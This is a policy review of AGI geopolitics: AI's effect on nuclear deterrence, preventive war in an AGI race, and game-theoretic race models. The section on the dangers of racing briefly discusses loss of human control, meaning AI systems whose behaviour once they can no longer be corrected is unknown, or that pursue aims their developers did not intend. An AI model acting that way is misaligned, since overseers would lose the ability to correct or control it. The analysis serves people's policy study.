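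Winter-Levy thinks that, of the ways to attack nuclear command, AI would most plausibly help with cyberattacks, which are also the hardest to assess. The American command system has more than 150 parts, which would make it difficult to disable completely. An attack that only delayed the order to retaliate could still give the attacker time to hunt for the submarines and trucks that carry missiles. But even cutting off a country's leaders might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to retaliate if its leaders were dead.

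For missile defence, AI could predict trajectories and help separate real warheads from decoys. But the defender has less than 30 minutes to stop possibly hundreds of missiles, and the attacker chooses where they come from. Decoys are also usually much cheaper than interceptors.

### Fearon's case that countermeasures would win

Fearon argues that even a superintelligence could not break the laws of physics or predict which route a general will choose by tossing a coin in private. He also doubts that it could reliably estimate the chance of success for an attack with thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse. A state cannot practise destroying another's entire nuclear force the way a computer can practise chess, by playing millions of games.

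He then lists options for the defender, many of which need no AGI. Engineers can disconnect nuclear command systems from outside networks more thoroughly and use printed code tables for messages that must go by radio. If AI made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, an idea Fearon credits to Andrew Lim. Against a perfect missile shield, a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into the enemy's country or send them to its ports by underwater drone. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to bypass American missile defences.

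*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib 2025, republished by LawAI) notes that the first nuclear bombs contained no computing equipment. Even a brilliant hacker would find little to attack in a weapon that needs no computer.

Fearon also cites Edward Geist of RAND, who argues that the central task of a first strike, combining data from many sensors to find every weapon, may be beyond any possible computer. Winter-Levy hesitates to go that far. Computer science results about what computers cannot do often concern exact answers to the hardest cases, while an attacker could settle for a good approximation. But an approximation would still leave some chance of missing a submarine, and even a small chance may be enough to deter an attack.

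The main weakness in Fearon's case is that he shows countermeasures exist but doesn't estimate how long they would take. Digging new missile shelters or moving submarines to a lake could take years. He accepts that AGI might weaken a state's second strike under its current arrangements, and that restoring it could be dangerous and expensive. Still, to take advantage of this, an attacker would have to finish its own preparations before the defender restored its second strike.

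Fearon also concedes that AGI could matter in smaller conflicts. For example, China might use better targeting to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. That could change who controls the island even if both countries kept their nuclear deterrents. His argument is therefore good evidence that AGI would not let one state dominate the world, but much weaker evidence that Taiwan would be safe.

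### The case that AI could defeat deterrence

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, makes the most detailed recent argument against Fearon's position. He claims that the high cost of countering nuclear forces, rather than physics, has protected them. During the Cold War, stopping an additional missile cost much more than building it. Pimpale expects AI to reduce the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. The state leading in AI could then build several enormous systems at once, such as radar satellites that search for submarines and trucks, underwater drones that follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

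This is a serious reply because the defender's countermeasures cost money too. If the leader can build interceptors more cheaply than a rival can build missiles, the rival cannot overcome them by building more missiles. Pimpale adds that very accurate missiles could use small warheads and kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which might weaken a leader's moral reluctance to strike.

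Pimpale's own figures support a smaller change, though. In his example, a missile costs 1 million dollars and an interceptor 10 million. A tenfold saving would make the two equally expensive, but he assumes a hundredfold saving, which cuts the interceptor's cost to 100,000 dollars. He also uses the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research, 21 or 22 per cent on administration and sales, and the rest on making and launching rockets. If AI did all the research, administration and sales at no cost, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three.

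Larger savings would have to come from materials, components and factory work. Pimpale gives the example of the star tracker, a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing. It can cost over 100,000 dollars although its parts may cost only a few thousand, because buyers pay mainly for design and testing. Savings of this kind could spread through the whole supply chain, but decoys would remain cheap, and a satellite part made in small numbers is a poor guide to the cost of mass-produced interceptors.

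Rivals would see thousands of new satellites being launched and could respond before the launches were finished. They might not see an improvement in how the leader analyses data it already collects. Winter-Levy explains that such an improvement could open a dangerous period in which one state's weapons were exposed without that state knowing. The outcome would depend on whether AI improved faster than the threatened state could adapt. He notes that the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s, but never good enough for a disarming first strike.

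An attacker might also accept failing to destroy some of an enemy's weapons. Much academic theory holds that destroying 90 per cent of them is pointless if the rest can still destroy the attacker's cities, but the US government has long preferred "damage limitation", the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If an American president believed that AI could reduce the damage that much, the president's threats in a crisis might become more credible, even without any intention to strike. This could give the leading state more bargaining power without giving it control over its rivals.

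Even complete success might not give a state control over its rivals. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not use its monopoly to dictate to the Soviet Union. It later failed to defeat the Taliban despite its technological superiority. On present evidence, a lasting and reliable ability to disarm a major nuclear power looks unlikely. A brief opportunity after very fast AI progress is harder to rule out, because the defender may not have time to take the steps Fearon lists.

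### Whether a lead would bring economic dominance

A country might gain a decisive advantage through faster economic growth, without having to defeat its rivals. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes how most economies grew at similar, slow rates for centuries until the Industrial Revolution put the industrialising countries far ahead, and asks whether AI could cause a second such divergence.

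Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* describes how one country might gain a decisive advantage through economic growth. Two economies that grow at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes. After AGI, growth might keep accelerating, because AI workers would produce the wealth that pays for more AI workers. A country that entered this phase first would then keep pulling further ahead. Forethought concludes that the leader could eventually produce over 99 per cent of world output, but only if it tried hard to do so.

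A six-month lead alone would give one state almost all of world output only if growth were very fast. Suppose the rest of the world follows the leader's path six months later. If economies double every year, the leader's economy will be about 41 per cent larger than the rest of the world's. To produce 99 per cent of world output, the leader would have to grow 99-fold in those six months, doubling about every four weeks. With slower growth, it would need a longer lead or some way of holding back its rivals, such as refusing to sell them its AI systems.

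Technological leads have usually eroded. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a post about research on this question, cites Britain's monopoly in machinery and American dominance in semiconductors as examples. It also warns that two countries' economies can diverge even as their AI models become equally good. According to RAND, the main dispute is whether AGI will spread to rivals, as technologies usually do, or let the leader entrench its position permanently.

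Spying has helped rivals catch up in the past, but automation might make it harder. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that a laboratory staffed by AI would have almost no people who could leak its secrets. The commenter thinks even a small country could then outgrow everyone else, provided that nobody attacked it or cut off its trade, which is a lot to assume. In *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Ahmed and Chorev (2026) expect leading powers to keep depending on other countries for resources, which would give those countries some leverage.

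### Diffusion theory and AI as normal technology

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain most from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, when they spread it through their whole economy. The country that invents it, or dominates the new industry around it, may gain less. Spreading the technology takes decades and depends on what Ding calls skill infrastructure, the schools, universities and technical standards that produce large numbers of ordinary engineers.

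In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in new science-based industries such as chemicals. Ding argues that the United States nevertheless became the leading economy because it spread machine tools and the manufacture of interchangeable parts across many industries. A century later, Japan took large shares of the markets for consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected its economy to overtake theirs. It never did, and computers spread more widely in the American economy than in Japan's.

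If AGI follows this pattern, a six-month lead in the laboratory matters little, and China's emphasis on adoption looks like a sound strategy for gaining power. But Ding's theory is based on only a few industrial revolutions, and in all of them workers had to learn the new technology before their employers could use it. The theory also explains changes in economic power over decades, so it does not rule out a sudden military advantage.

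The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extend the case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to major technologies such as electricity or the internet. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and changing how people and organisations work, and each stage has different limits on its speed. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and production lines around them, which took about 40 years. Hospitals and power companies also have good reason to move slowly, because their mistakes can kill people.

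One reply is that AGI could handle much of its own adoption. Earlier machines spread only as people learned to use them. A system that matched people at most cognitive tasks could study a company's records, write the software it needed, train the staff and then do much of the work. Companies would not have to wait for a new generation of engineers to be trained, because the system could do the engineering. New companies could also build their operations around AGI from the start and take customers from older ones, so the older companies' reluctance to change might not slow the economy for long.

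This weakens Ding's argument about skills more than it weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about institutions. AGI could write an application to a drug regulator in an afternoon, but the clinical trial would still have to follow patients for months or years. But governments could relax some rules, as they did during the Covid pandemic, and an army can order its units to adopt a system that a hospital would refuse.

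If AGI does spread itself, rivals could benefit too. A Chinese company that copied an American AGI would get a system that could install itself across Chinese industry. The inventor would keep its advantage only if it could prevent copying or run many more copies than its rivals. Katzke and Futerman note that a state might gain more from spreading AGI through the economy than from developing it first.

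### What would settle each step

Evidence on some of these disputes could arrive before any state has a decisive advantage.

| Step | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research widens the lead | The leader's advantage in months of normal progress keeps growing after AI takes over most research | Research speeds up at first, then stalls for lack of chips or experimental results |
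| The lead becomes weapons | New hardware goes from design to regular use in a year or two, in large numbers | Designs improve quickly while testing and production take as long as before |
| The lead becomes wealth | Productivity rises across many industries within a few years, and much faster in the leading country | Gains stay within software companies, or appear in rival countries soon afterwards |
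| Rivals cannot answer | Exercises show that AI can follow quiet submarines for weeks despite decoys and noise | Cheap decoys and changes of route defeat the best tracking systems |
| The advantage lasts | Rivals with copied models still fall further behind in output | Rivals match the leader's output soon after they match its models |

Outsiders will learn least about whether submarines can be tracked, because a navy would keep secret both its ability to track a rival's submarines and any discovery that its own were exposed. A country can test AI trackers against its own submarines and use the results to improve their defences. But the only decisive test of whether it could find and destroy all of another state's nuclear weapons would be to attack them, which would start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent.

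## Theories of preventive war during a race to AGI

A state wages preventive war when it fights now because it expects to be weaker later, whereas it wages preemptive war when it strikes because it thinks an enemy attack is about to begin. A Chinese attack on American data centres to stop the United States from building AGI would be preventive, as would an American attack on Chinese laboratories to preserve an American monopoly on AGI. Leaders who expect AGI to give someone a decisive advantage might start such a war even if that expectation is wrong.

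### Why a rising power's promises are hard to believe

War is destructive, so two rivals could usually both do better by agreeing on roughly the terms a war would have produced. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon gives reasons they sometimes fail to agree. One is that states hide their strength and misjudge each other's. Another is the commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger can promise to be generous later, but nobody can make it keep that promise once it is strong.

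Suppose two states divide control of a sea route worth 100 this year and 100 next year. If they fight this year, the declining state has a 70 per cent chance of winning, and the winner takes everything in both years. By next year, the declining state's chance of winning will have fallen to 20 per cent. A war in either year reduces each side's payoff by 10.

War today is worth 130 to the declining state (70 per cent of 200, minus 10). If it keeps the peace, it can get at most 100 this year. Next year it could expect only 10 from a war (20 per cent of 100, minus 10), so the rising state would have no reason to offer it more than that. Peace is therefore worth at most 110, less than war today, so the declining state attacks.

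| Outcome | Declining state gets | Rising state gets |
|---|---|---|
| War today | 130 | 50 |
| Rising state gives up 70 each year | 140 | 60 |
| Rising state gives up everything this year, then uses its strength | 110 | 90 |

Both states would prefer the deal in the second row to war. The deal fails because the rising state would have to accept 30 next year when it could take 90. Neither side has misjudged anything, so better information would not prevent this war.

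A smaller shift in power could prevent the war. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 50 per cent, it could expect 40 next year, and the rising state could keep the peace by giving up 90 this year. A more destructive war would also change the result. If each side lost 50 by fighting, war today would be worth only 90 to the declining state, less than it could get in peace this year alone. Nuclear weapons help to keep the peace mainly by making war more destructive.

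A state about to build AGI could promise to share the wealth and leave its rival's government alone. But the rival would learn whether the promise would be kept only after losing the power to enforce it. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help countries make binding commitments. That might solve the problem eventually, but the rival would have to trust such a system before deciding whether to attack.

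### What raises and lowers the pressure to attack

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), from RAND, presents a framework for judging when AGI might lead to preventive war. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes its four variables in *Import AI 430* (2025): the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well preventive action would work, what harmful consequences it would have, and whether conflict with the rival looks inevitable.

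An expected shift in power gives a country the strongest motive for preventive war when the shift is large, fast and lasting. If AGI spreads slowly through companies and armies, a country that is behind has years to catch up and little reason to risk war. Waiting looks much more dangerous if AI systems improve themselves and change the military balance within months.

An attack must also delay the rival long enough to be worthwhile. If AGI depends on a few enormous data centres, destroying them might cause such a delay. Clark quotes RAND's advice to build dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres so that no single site is essential. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise calls for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient. In his essay in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, however, Karl Mueller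 points out that protection costs money and slows research, and that an attacker can choose to strike whatever the defender has left exposed.

A state that launches a missile strike on a nuclear power could lose its own cities in response, while one that launches a cyberattack might lose very little. Mueller notes that a state with little to lose from an attack has little reason to refrain, even if the attack will probably fail. Threats of retaliation may not do much to deter such attacks, because the victim might never prove who corrupted its software or sabotaged its power supply. Deterrence is therefore likely to work better against open war than against secret sabotage.

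Leaders have a motive for preventive war only if they also expect the stronger rival to use its power against them. Britain accepted the rise of the United States around 1900 partly because it did not expect the Americans to threaten its survival. It settled disputes with Washington and moved warships from the Americas to waters nearer home. Chinese and American leaders are much less likely to trust each other.

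Burdette and Demelash find the odds of an attack highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and military dominance, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's advantage to last. Such leaders would still have to believe that force could stop the shift in power without causing a general war that was just as bad. Leaders are unlikely to hold all these beliefs at once, which helps to explain why Burdette and Demelash consider the probability of war low in absolute terms. They base that judgement on an analysis of three scenarios, since no state has yet faced the choice.

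The study also finds that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both findings. One possible reason for the second, based on the four variables, is that a state with AGI would know what the technology could do and might have better weapons and defences, while a state without it would have to attack a stronger opponent on a guess. If this is right, the leading country, currently the United States, is the more likely attacker, and American planners who consider only how to deter a Chinese strike would miss the more probable case.

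### Strikes on nuclear programmes and wars that leaders rejected

Germany in 1914 is one of the best-known examples of a state that feared a rising rival. According to the German foreign minister's later account, the army chief, Helmuth von Moltke, told him that spring that Russia would finish rearming within two or three years and that Germany should fight before then. Historians still dispute how much this fear contributed to the First World War, but Moltke's reported reasoning closely matches the numerical example.

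Most later preventive attacks were much smaller. Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a reactor in Syria in 2007. A computer worm called Stuxnet, which journalists traced to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant around 2010. In June 2025 Israel killed several Iranian nuclear scientists and, with the United States, bombed Iran's nuclear sites. According to Mueller, nearly all the methods a state might use against a rival's AI programme have already been used preventively against nuclear and conventional weapons.

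Leaders have also considered preventive attacks and decided against them. The United States let its nuclear monopoly end in 1949 without attacking the Soviet Union. The following year, the policy paper NSC-68 rejected preventive war, partly because bombing alone would probably not make Moscow surrender. American officials studied ways to destroy China's nuclear facilities in 1963 and 1964, but President Johnson's advisers opposed an unprovoked strike, and China tested a bomb a few weeks later. In 1994 the Clinton administration prepared to strike a North Korean reactor but feared a war that would devastate South Korea, and it negotiated instead.

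States have attacked nuclear programmes only in countries that had no nuclear weapons. This suggests that China and the United States, which both have them, would be very cautious about bombing each other's laboratories. But there are few cases, and NSC-68, the 1950 US policy paper that rejected preventive war against the Soviet Union, did not claim that Soviet bombs would let Moscow rule the world permanently. Leaders who believed that AGI would give a rival that power might accept far greater danger to prevent it.

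Rendall and colleagues use the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to argue that leaders might risk nuclear war to keep a rival from having AGI. President Kennedy accepted a real risk of nuclear war to stop the Soviet Union from keeping missiles in Cuba. The case is good evidence that leaders will take such risks, but Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an immediate air strike, which left time to negotiate. The Soviet Union then shipped the missiles home, and the United States could confirm their removal from the air. Other states could not verify in the same way that a state had given up AGI, because it could keep a hidden copy.

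Preventive attacks can also rest on bad information or backfire. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly to stop a nuclear weapons programme that had ended more than a decade earlier. After the Osirak strike, Iraq had started a larger, secret effort to enrich uranium. An attack on commercial data centres could similarly persuade the victim to move AI research into a protected military programme, where outsiders would know even less about it.

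### How AI differs from a nuclear programme

A state that wants a nuclear bomb needs uranium or plutonium, and the plants that produce them are hard to replace. The nearest AI equivalent is a data centre big enough to train the most advanced models. If developers need ever larger sites, it is reasonable to compare an attack on one to Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor. The comparison is weaker if they can spread training across many locations, or if the most important advance is a better algorithm. An attack that destroyed a company's largest data centre would leave its staff alive, and copies of its model weights would probably survive elsewhere.

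An attacker would also have trouble choosing the right moment. Mueller expects outsiders to find it hard to monitor progress towards AGI precisely. Rendall and colleagues think that a preventive attack would be more likely if a rival's systems were evidently in an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid recursive self-improvement. But the evidence might be on a private company's computers. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that a rise to superintelligence that took months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond. A sudden breakthrough might not give it that time. A slower change would give a rival more time to attack but also more time to catch up.

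RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a notice of one of its papers on preventive action, says uncertainty could push leaders to strike because the worst case looks so bad, or to hold back because they cannot tell how large or close the threat is. Bombing a company that sells office software would also be much harder to justify than bombing a suspected weapons plant.

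Private ownership of AGI could raise or lower the risk of preventive war. A president might promise restraint but be unable to bind the company that owned the AGI, or even the next president, which makes the commitment problem worse. But Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control and use a system built by an American company, and so fear it less.

China's leaders might also prefer to let the Americans build AGI first and then copy it. A stolen AI model is ready to use if the thief has enough chips, whereas a country that steals a bomb design must still produce the nuclear material. Destroying the laboratory would remove the chance to steal from it, so a government that expects to catch up easily has a good reason not to attack. Tighter security at American laboratories would slow China's progress but could also make waiting and copying less attractive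 to Beijing as a peaceful option.

The resulting conflict might therefore look more like the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges than Israel's air strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) hope to base deterrence on the threat of such sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A larger war could begin over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues fear that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to become a war. Mueller adds that either side might attack the other's AI industry in a war that began for unrelated reasons.

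### Would reaching AGI faster be safer?

In the same volume as Mueller's essay, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives. Governments would know that something powerful was coming but not how close their rivals were or what they meant to do with it. This uncertainty could intensify the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe and lead them to respond. Kreps compares the period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between Washington and Moscow contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A quick and fairly open transition to AGI would shorten this period.

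She also expects AGI to help once it exists. A government could use it to estimate how a blockade would affect an opponent's domestic politics, or how a rival would interpret troop movements. Rivals would keep their own systems but could agree on common formats and assumptions for testing. If their forecasts were then similar, each side would have a better idea of which actions the other would find threatening.

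Kreps concedes that systems could share mistakes, and that a government may lose ground if it reveals its progress and a rival does not. She suggests limited openness, such as publishing test results and tracking computing power and energy use. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to increase secrecy. If they are right, the policy Kreps recommends would undermine the openness it needs, because companies and governments in a close race have strong reasons to hide what they know.

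Better information would prevent only some wars. The 2003 invasion of Iraq supports Kreps, since a clearer view of Iraq's weapons programmes would have removed the main public argument for invading. The outbreak of war in 1914 does not, because German generals knew about Russia's rearmament and were alarmed by it. In the numerical example, both states know exactly how much power will shift, and they still fight. Accurate news that a rival was three months from AGI could itself persuade a government to attack.

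Kreps also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. If the shorter forecasts of late 2026 are correct, the uncertain period will be brief whatever governments do, so there is less to gain from speeding up. Her strongest point is that openness can reduce misjudgement, and governments could publish more about their progress without accelerating it.

### The three dangers of racing

Rendall and colleagues also worry about misjudgement, but they conclude that the United States should avoid a race. The first danger they identify is that the United States might lose, since only one country can be first to superintelligence.

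A race to AGI could lead to war through a preventive attack, or because two states each entered a confrontation expecting to win. Analysts can count planes and missiles, but they have no reliable way to measure AI capabilities, and one side might not know that its networks had already been compromised. Leaders would have less time to decide as military systems became faster, and a weaker state might let AI make nuclear launch decisions for fear of losing the chance to retaliate.

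The third danger, loss of human control, has no real precedent in earlier arms races. Developers train AI by rewarding behaviour that looks right, but this does not show why a system behaves that way or what it would do once they could no longer correct it. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing leaves less time to solve this problem and moves staff and money away from it. Racing would also make it harder for Chinese and American researchers to work on the problem together.

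There is some evidence that competition already weakens safety standards. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, observed in 2025 that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed the companies to relax safeguards if competitors did. He also found that outside testers typically had days or weeks with new models, while companies had sometimes held earlier models back for months. He accepts that better testing methods may explain part of the change.

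Aschenbrenner argued that the danger of losing control of superintelligence is a reason to race, because a country with a comfortable lead could use some of it to make superintelligence safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not start a preventive war before the United States got that far. It also assumes that Washington would use the lead for safety. The first objection is weaker if such a war is as unlikely as Burdette and Demelash think. The second is more serious, because Washington may think a lead of a few months is too small to use for safety.

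Slowing down alone would not remove the third danger either. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that developers who ignore safety may reach superintelligence first, and that when many can act, the least cautious may determine the outcome for everyone. They therefore recommend joint safety research, which could help whoever reached superintelligence first. The US government could support that research without deciding whether to race, as long as the shared work did not reveal how to build more capable systems.

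### What to tell leaders

Clark sees a dilemma for anyone who advises governments on AGI. Leaders who believe AGI might be very powerful can prepare for it, but that belief also makes a preventive attack more attractive.

Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. This would make them less likely to start a war over it, but also less likely to guard against losing control of it. Uninformed leaders could also change their minds suddenly after an alarming demonstration, with no time to check what it meant.

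Advisers can reduce the problem by being specific. They can say that AGI may arrive soon without saying that the first country to build it will dominate the others. They can also explain how a nuclear power could protect its ability to retaliate and how quickly rivals have copied earlier models. Public statements are harder to qualify. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's September 2026 declaration, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Chinese planners can also read.

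## Game-theoretic models of the race

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Analysts use it to check whether both governments would have to race if President Trump is right that whoever wins AI wins. They write down each state's options and how much it values each outcome, then work out which choices would be stable. The answer depends mainly on how bad the states think a disaster would be and on whether one state's restraint would make a disaster less likely.

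### A worked example

Suppose two states each choose to accelerate AGI development or to restrain it. If only one accelerates, it gets 10 and the other gets 0, and if both make the same choice, each gets 5. Each state that accelerates also lowers both payoffs by the expected harm from a disaster, which is the harm multiplied by the disaster's probability. The numbers are invented for illustration.

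In this example, the prize is worth 10, and each state that accelerates lowers both states' payoffs by 2. If both restrain, each receives 5. If only one accelerates, it receives 8 (10 minus 2) and the other receives −2. If both accelerate, they split the prize and each loses 4, which leaves each with 1.

A state's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other state does. Accelerating yields 8 instead of 5 if the rival restrains, and 1 instead of −2 if the rival accelerates. Both states therefore accelerate. This is an equilibrium because neither could do better by changing only its own choice, yet both would prefer mutual restraint, which would give each of them 5. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

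If the cost rises to 6, accelerating yields 4 instead of 5 against a restrained rival, and −7 instead of −6 against an accelerating one. Each state then does best by showing restraint, whatever the other does, so neither needs a treaty or trust in the other.

The total harm might also be the same whether one state accelerates or several do, which would make sense if a single uncontrolled system could do all the damage. If that harm is 6, each state does best by matching its rival. A state still prefers to restrain if its rival does, but if the rival accelerates, the state suffers the harm anyway and gets −1 by accelerating instead of −6 by restraining.

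| Outcome (accelerating state first) | Cost of 2 per accelerating state | Cost of 6 per accelerating state | Cost of 6, once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| One accelerates | 8, −2 | 4, −6 | 4, −6 |
| Both accelerate | 1, 1 | −7, −7 | −1, −1 |
| Equilibrium | Both accelerate | Both restrain | Either, if both do the same |

The matching game is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they cooperate but can each catch a hare alone. Its payoffs have the same order as in the standard version in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. Mutual restraint is stable but fragile. With these payoffs, a state should restrain itself only if it thinks its rival has a greater than five-in-six chance of doing the same.

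The two states may also disagree about the risk, and their beliefs about its size and form determine which game they are playing. Suppose American leaders put the one-off loss at 6 and Chinese leaders put it at 2. China then accelerates whatever the United States does, and the United States, knowing this, does best to accelerate too. If each accelerating state added its own loss, the United States would instead hold back and let China lead.

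### RAND's prisoner's dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) studies a more general version of the matching game. It defines AGI as AI that could replace human thinking in most or all of the work that matters to an economy or an army, and assumes that exactly one of two countries develops it. Each country chooses either "baseline" development or "accelerated" development, which puts less effort into reducing risk.

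The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. A country that stays at baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either country accelerates, both pay a single cost, c, which covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

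The left side is a country's extra chance of being first from accelerating alone, multiplied by the advantage of being first. Suppose A is 10, B is 0 and x is 0.2. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 80 per cent, which is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3. Both countries accelerate if c is 2, but if c is 4, each does best by matching the other, so mutual restraint becomes stable.

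A government could also reach that point without changing anyone's view of catastrophe. If a rival can copy AGI cheaply, the second country does nearly as well as the first. With B at 9, accelerating alone is worth only 0.3, which even a small shared risk outweighs. A promise to share the benefits would have the same effect if the rival believed it, but the commitment problem makes it hard to believe.

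However large the cost c is, a country in this model never does best by restraining while its rival accelerates, because its restraint doesn't reduce that cost. Abraham and colleagues call their model mathematically neutral, and it does treat both countries alike, but using a single cost rules out unilateral restraint by assumption. They acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries created more risk than one.

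### When the choice is repeated

Countries can revise their policies many times before AGI arrives, so Abraham and colleagues also let them choose in rounds. In each round there is a probability p that AGI does not arrive, and the countries collect interim returns from ordinary AI instead. Each gets C if both stay at baseline and D if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone gets F. If each country must pick one policy and keep it until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is stable when

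((1 − p) / p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

With the earlier numbers and a cost of 2, the term in square brackets is 1. If AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving in each round, C must exceed F by more than 1. If the chance is 10 per cent, a margin of 0.12 is enough. The RAND team concludes that a longer wait for AGI makes cooperation easier, but this holds only if careful development yields a higher payoff in the meantime. If the country that rushes gains more from each new model, which seems at least as likely, mutual restraint requires a cost above 3, and a longer wait makes restraint harder to sustain.

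The threat of punishment can help sustain an agreement. Under a "grim trigger", both countries stay at baseline until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. Suppose C is 1, D is 0.5 and F is 1.5, so a country that cheats gains in the short run. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, keeping the agreement is worth 14 to a country and breaking it 8.7. If the chance is 90 per cent, keeping it is worth about 5.1 and breaking it about 5.9. An agreement that holds while AGI looks ten years away could therefore collapse when both countries expect it next year, and the shorter forecasts of late 2026 would make such an agreement harder to keep.

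The threat works only if each country can detect cheating, which is why Abraham and colleagues want ways to verify restraint. In their model, a country's chance of finishing first depends only on the choices made in the current round. A country therefore cannot build up a lead by cheating, which makes cheating less useful than it might be. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms that can build a lead, because rivals see their internal systems only after a delay. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a firm can build before anyone responds, and the more it gains by breaking an agreement to slow down.

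### Sabotage as the equilibrium

A state can also hold its rival back instead of speeding up. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, models the United States and China as players who can cooperate or sabotage each other. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but in a single round each side does best by sabotaging the other. Both sides therefore carry out the sabotage that states would only threaten under MAIM.

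Root then adds wonder weapons, repeated rounds and preemptive strikes, and each addition makes the rivalry worse. Repeated rounds can instead ease the rivalry in the model by Abraham and colleagues. The two results may be compatible, because repetition discourages cheating when the victim can punish it later, but an attack that leaves the victim too weak to respond may become more attractive if there are future rounds to win.

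Cooperation becomes possible again when Root includes risks that accumulate, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems, and AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Both RAND papers therefore find that a large enough shared danger can make rivals cooperate. This result about incentives is not evidence that the danger is that large.

### How much safety developers give up

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) replaces the binary choice between accelerating and restraining with a safety level, s, which each team sets anywhere from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

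Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity, so at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and µ, so a high µ means that capability matters more than skimping on safety.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams cuts its safety level by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

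s = µ / (e × n)

Two teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1 both choose a safety level of one half, so half of such races end in disaster.

If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risk. If everyone knows everything, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A leader with a narrow lead has to cut its precautions because the team behind could otherwise overtake it by cutting more. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

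| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The danger is lower when enmity is lower and when success depends more on skill than on risk-taking. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With the importance of skill (µ) at 10 and enmity (e) at 1, the risk is 1.3 per cent for two teams but 0.5 per cent for five, because the best of five teams is less likely to be a weak one that takes risks.

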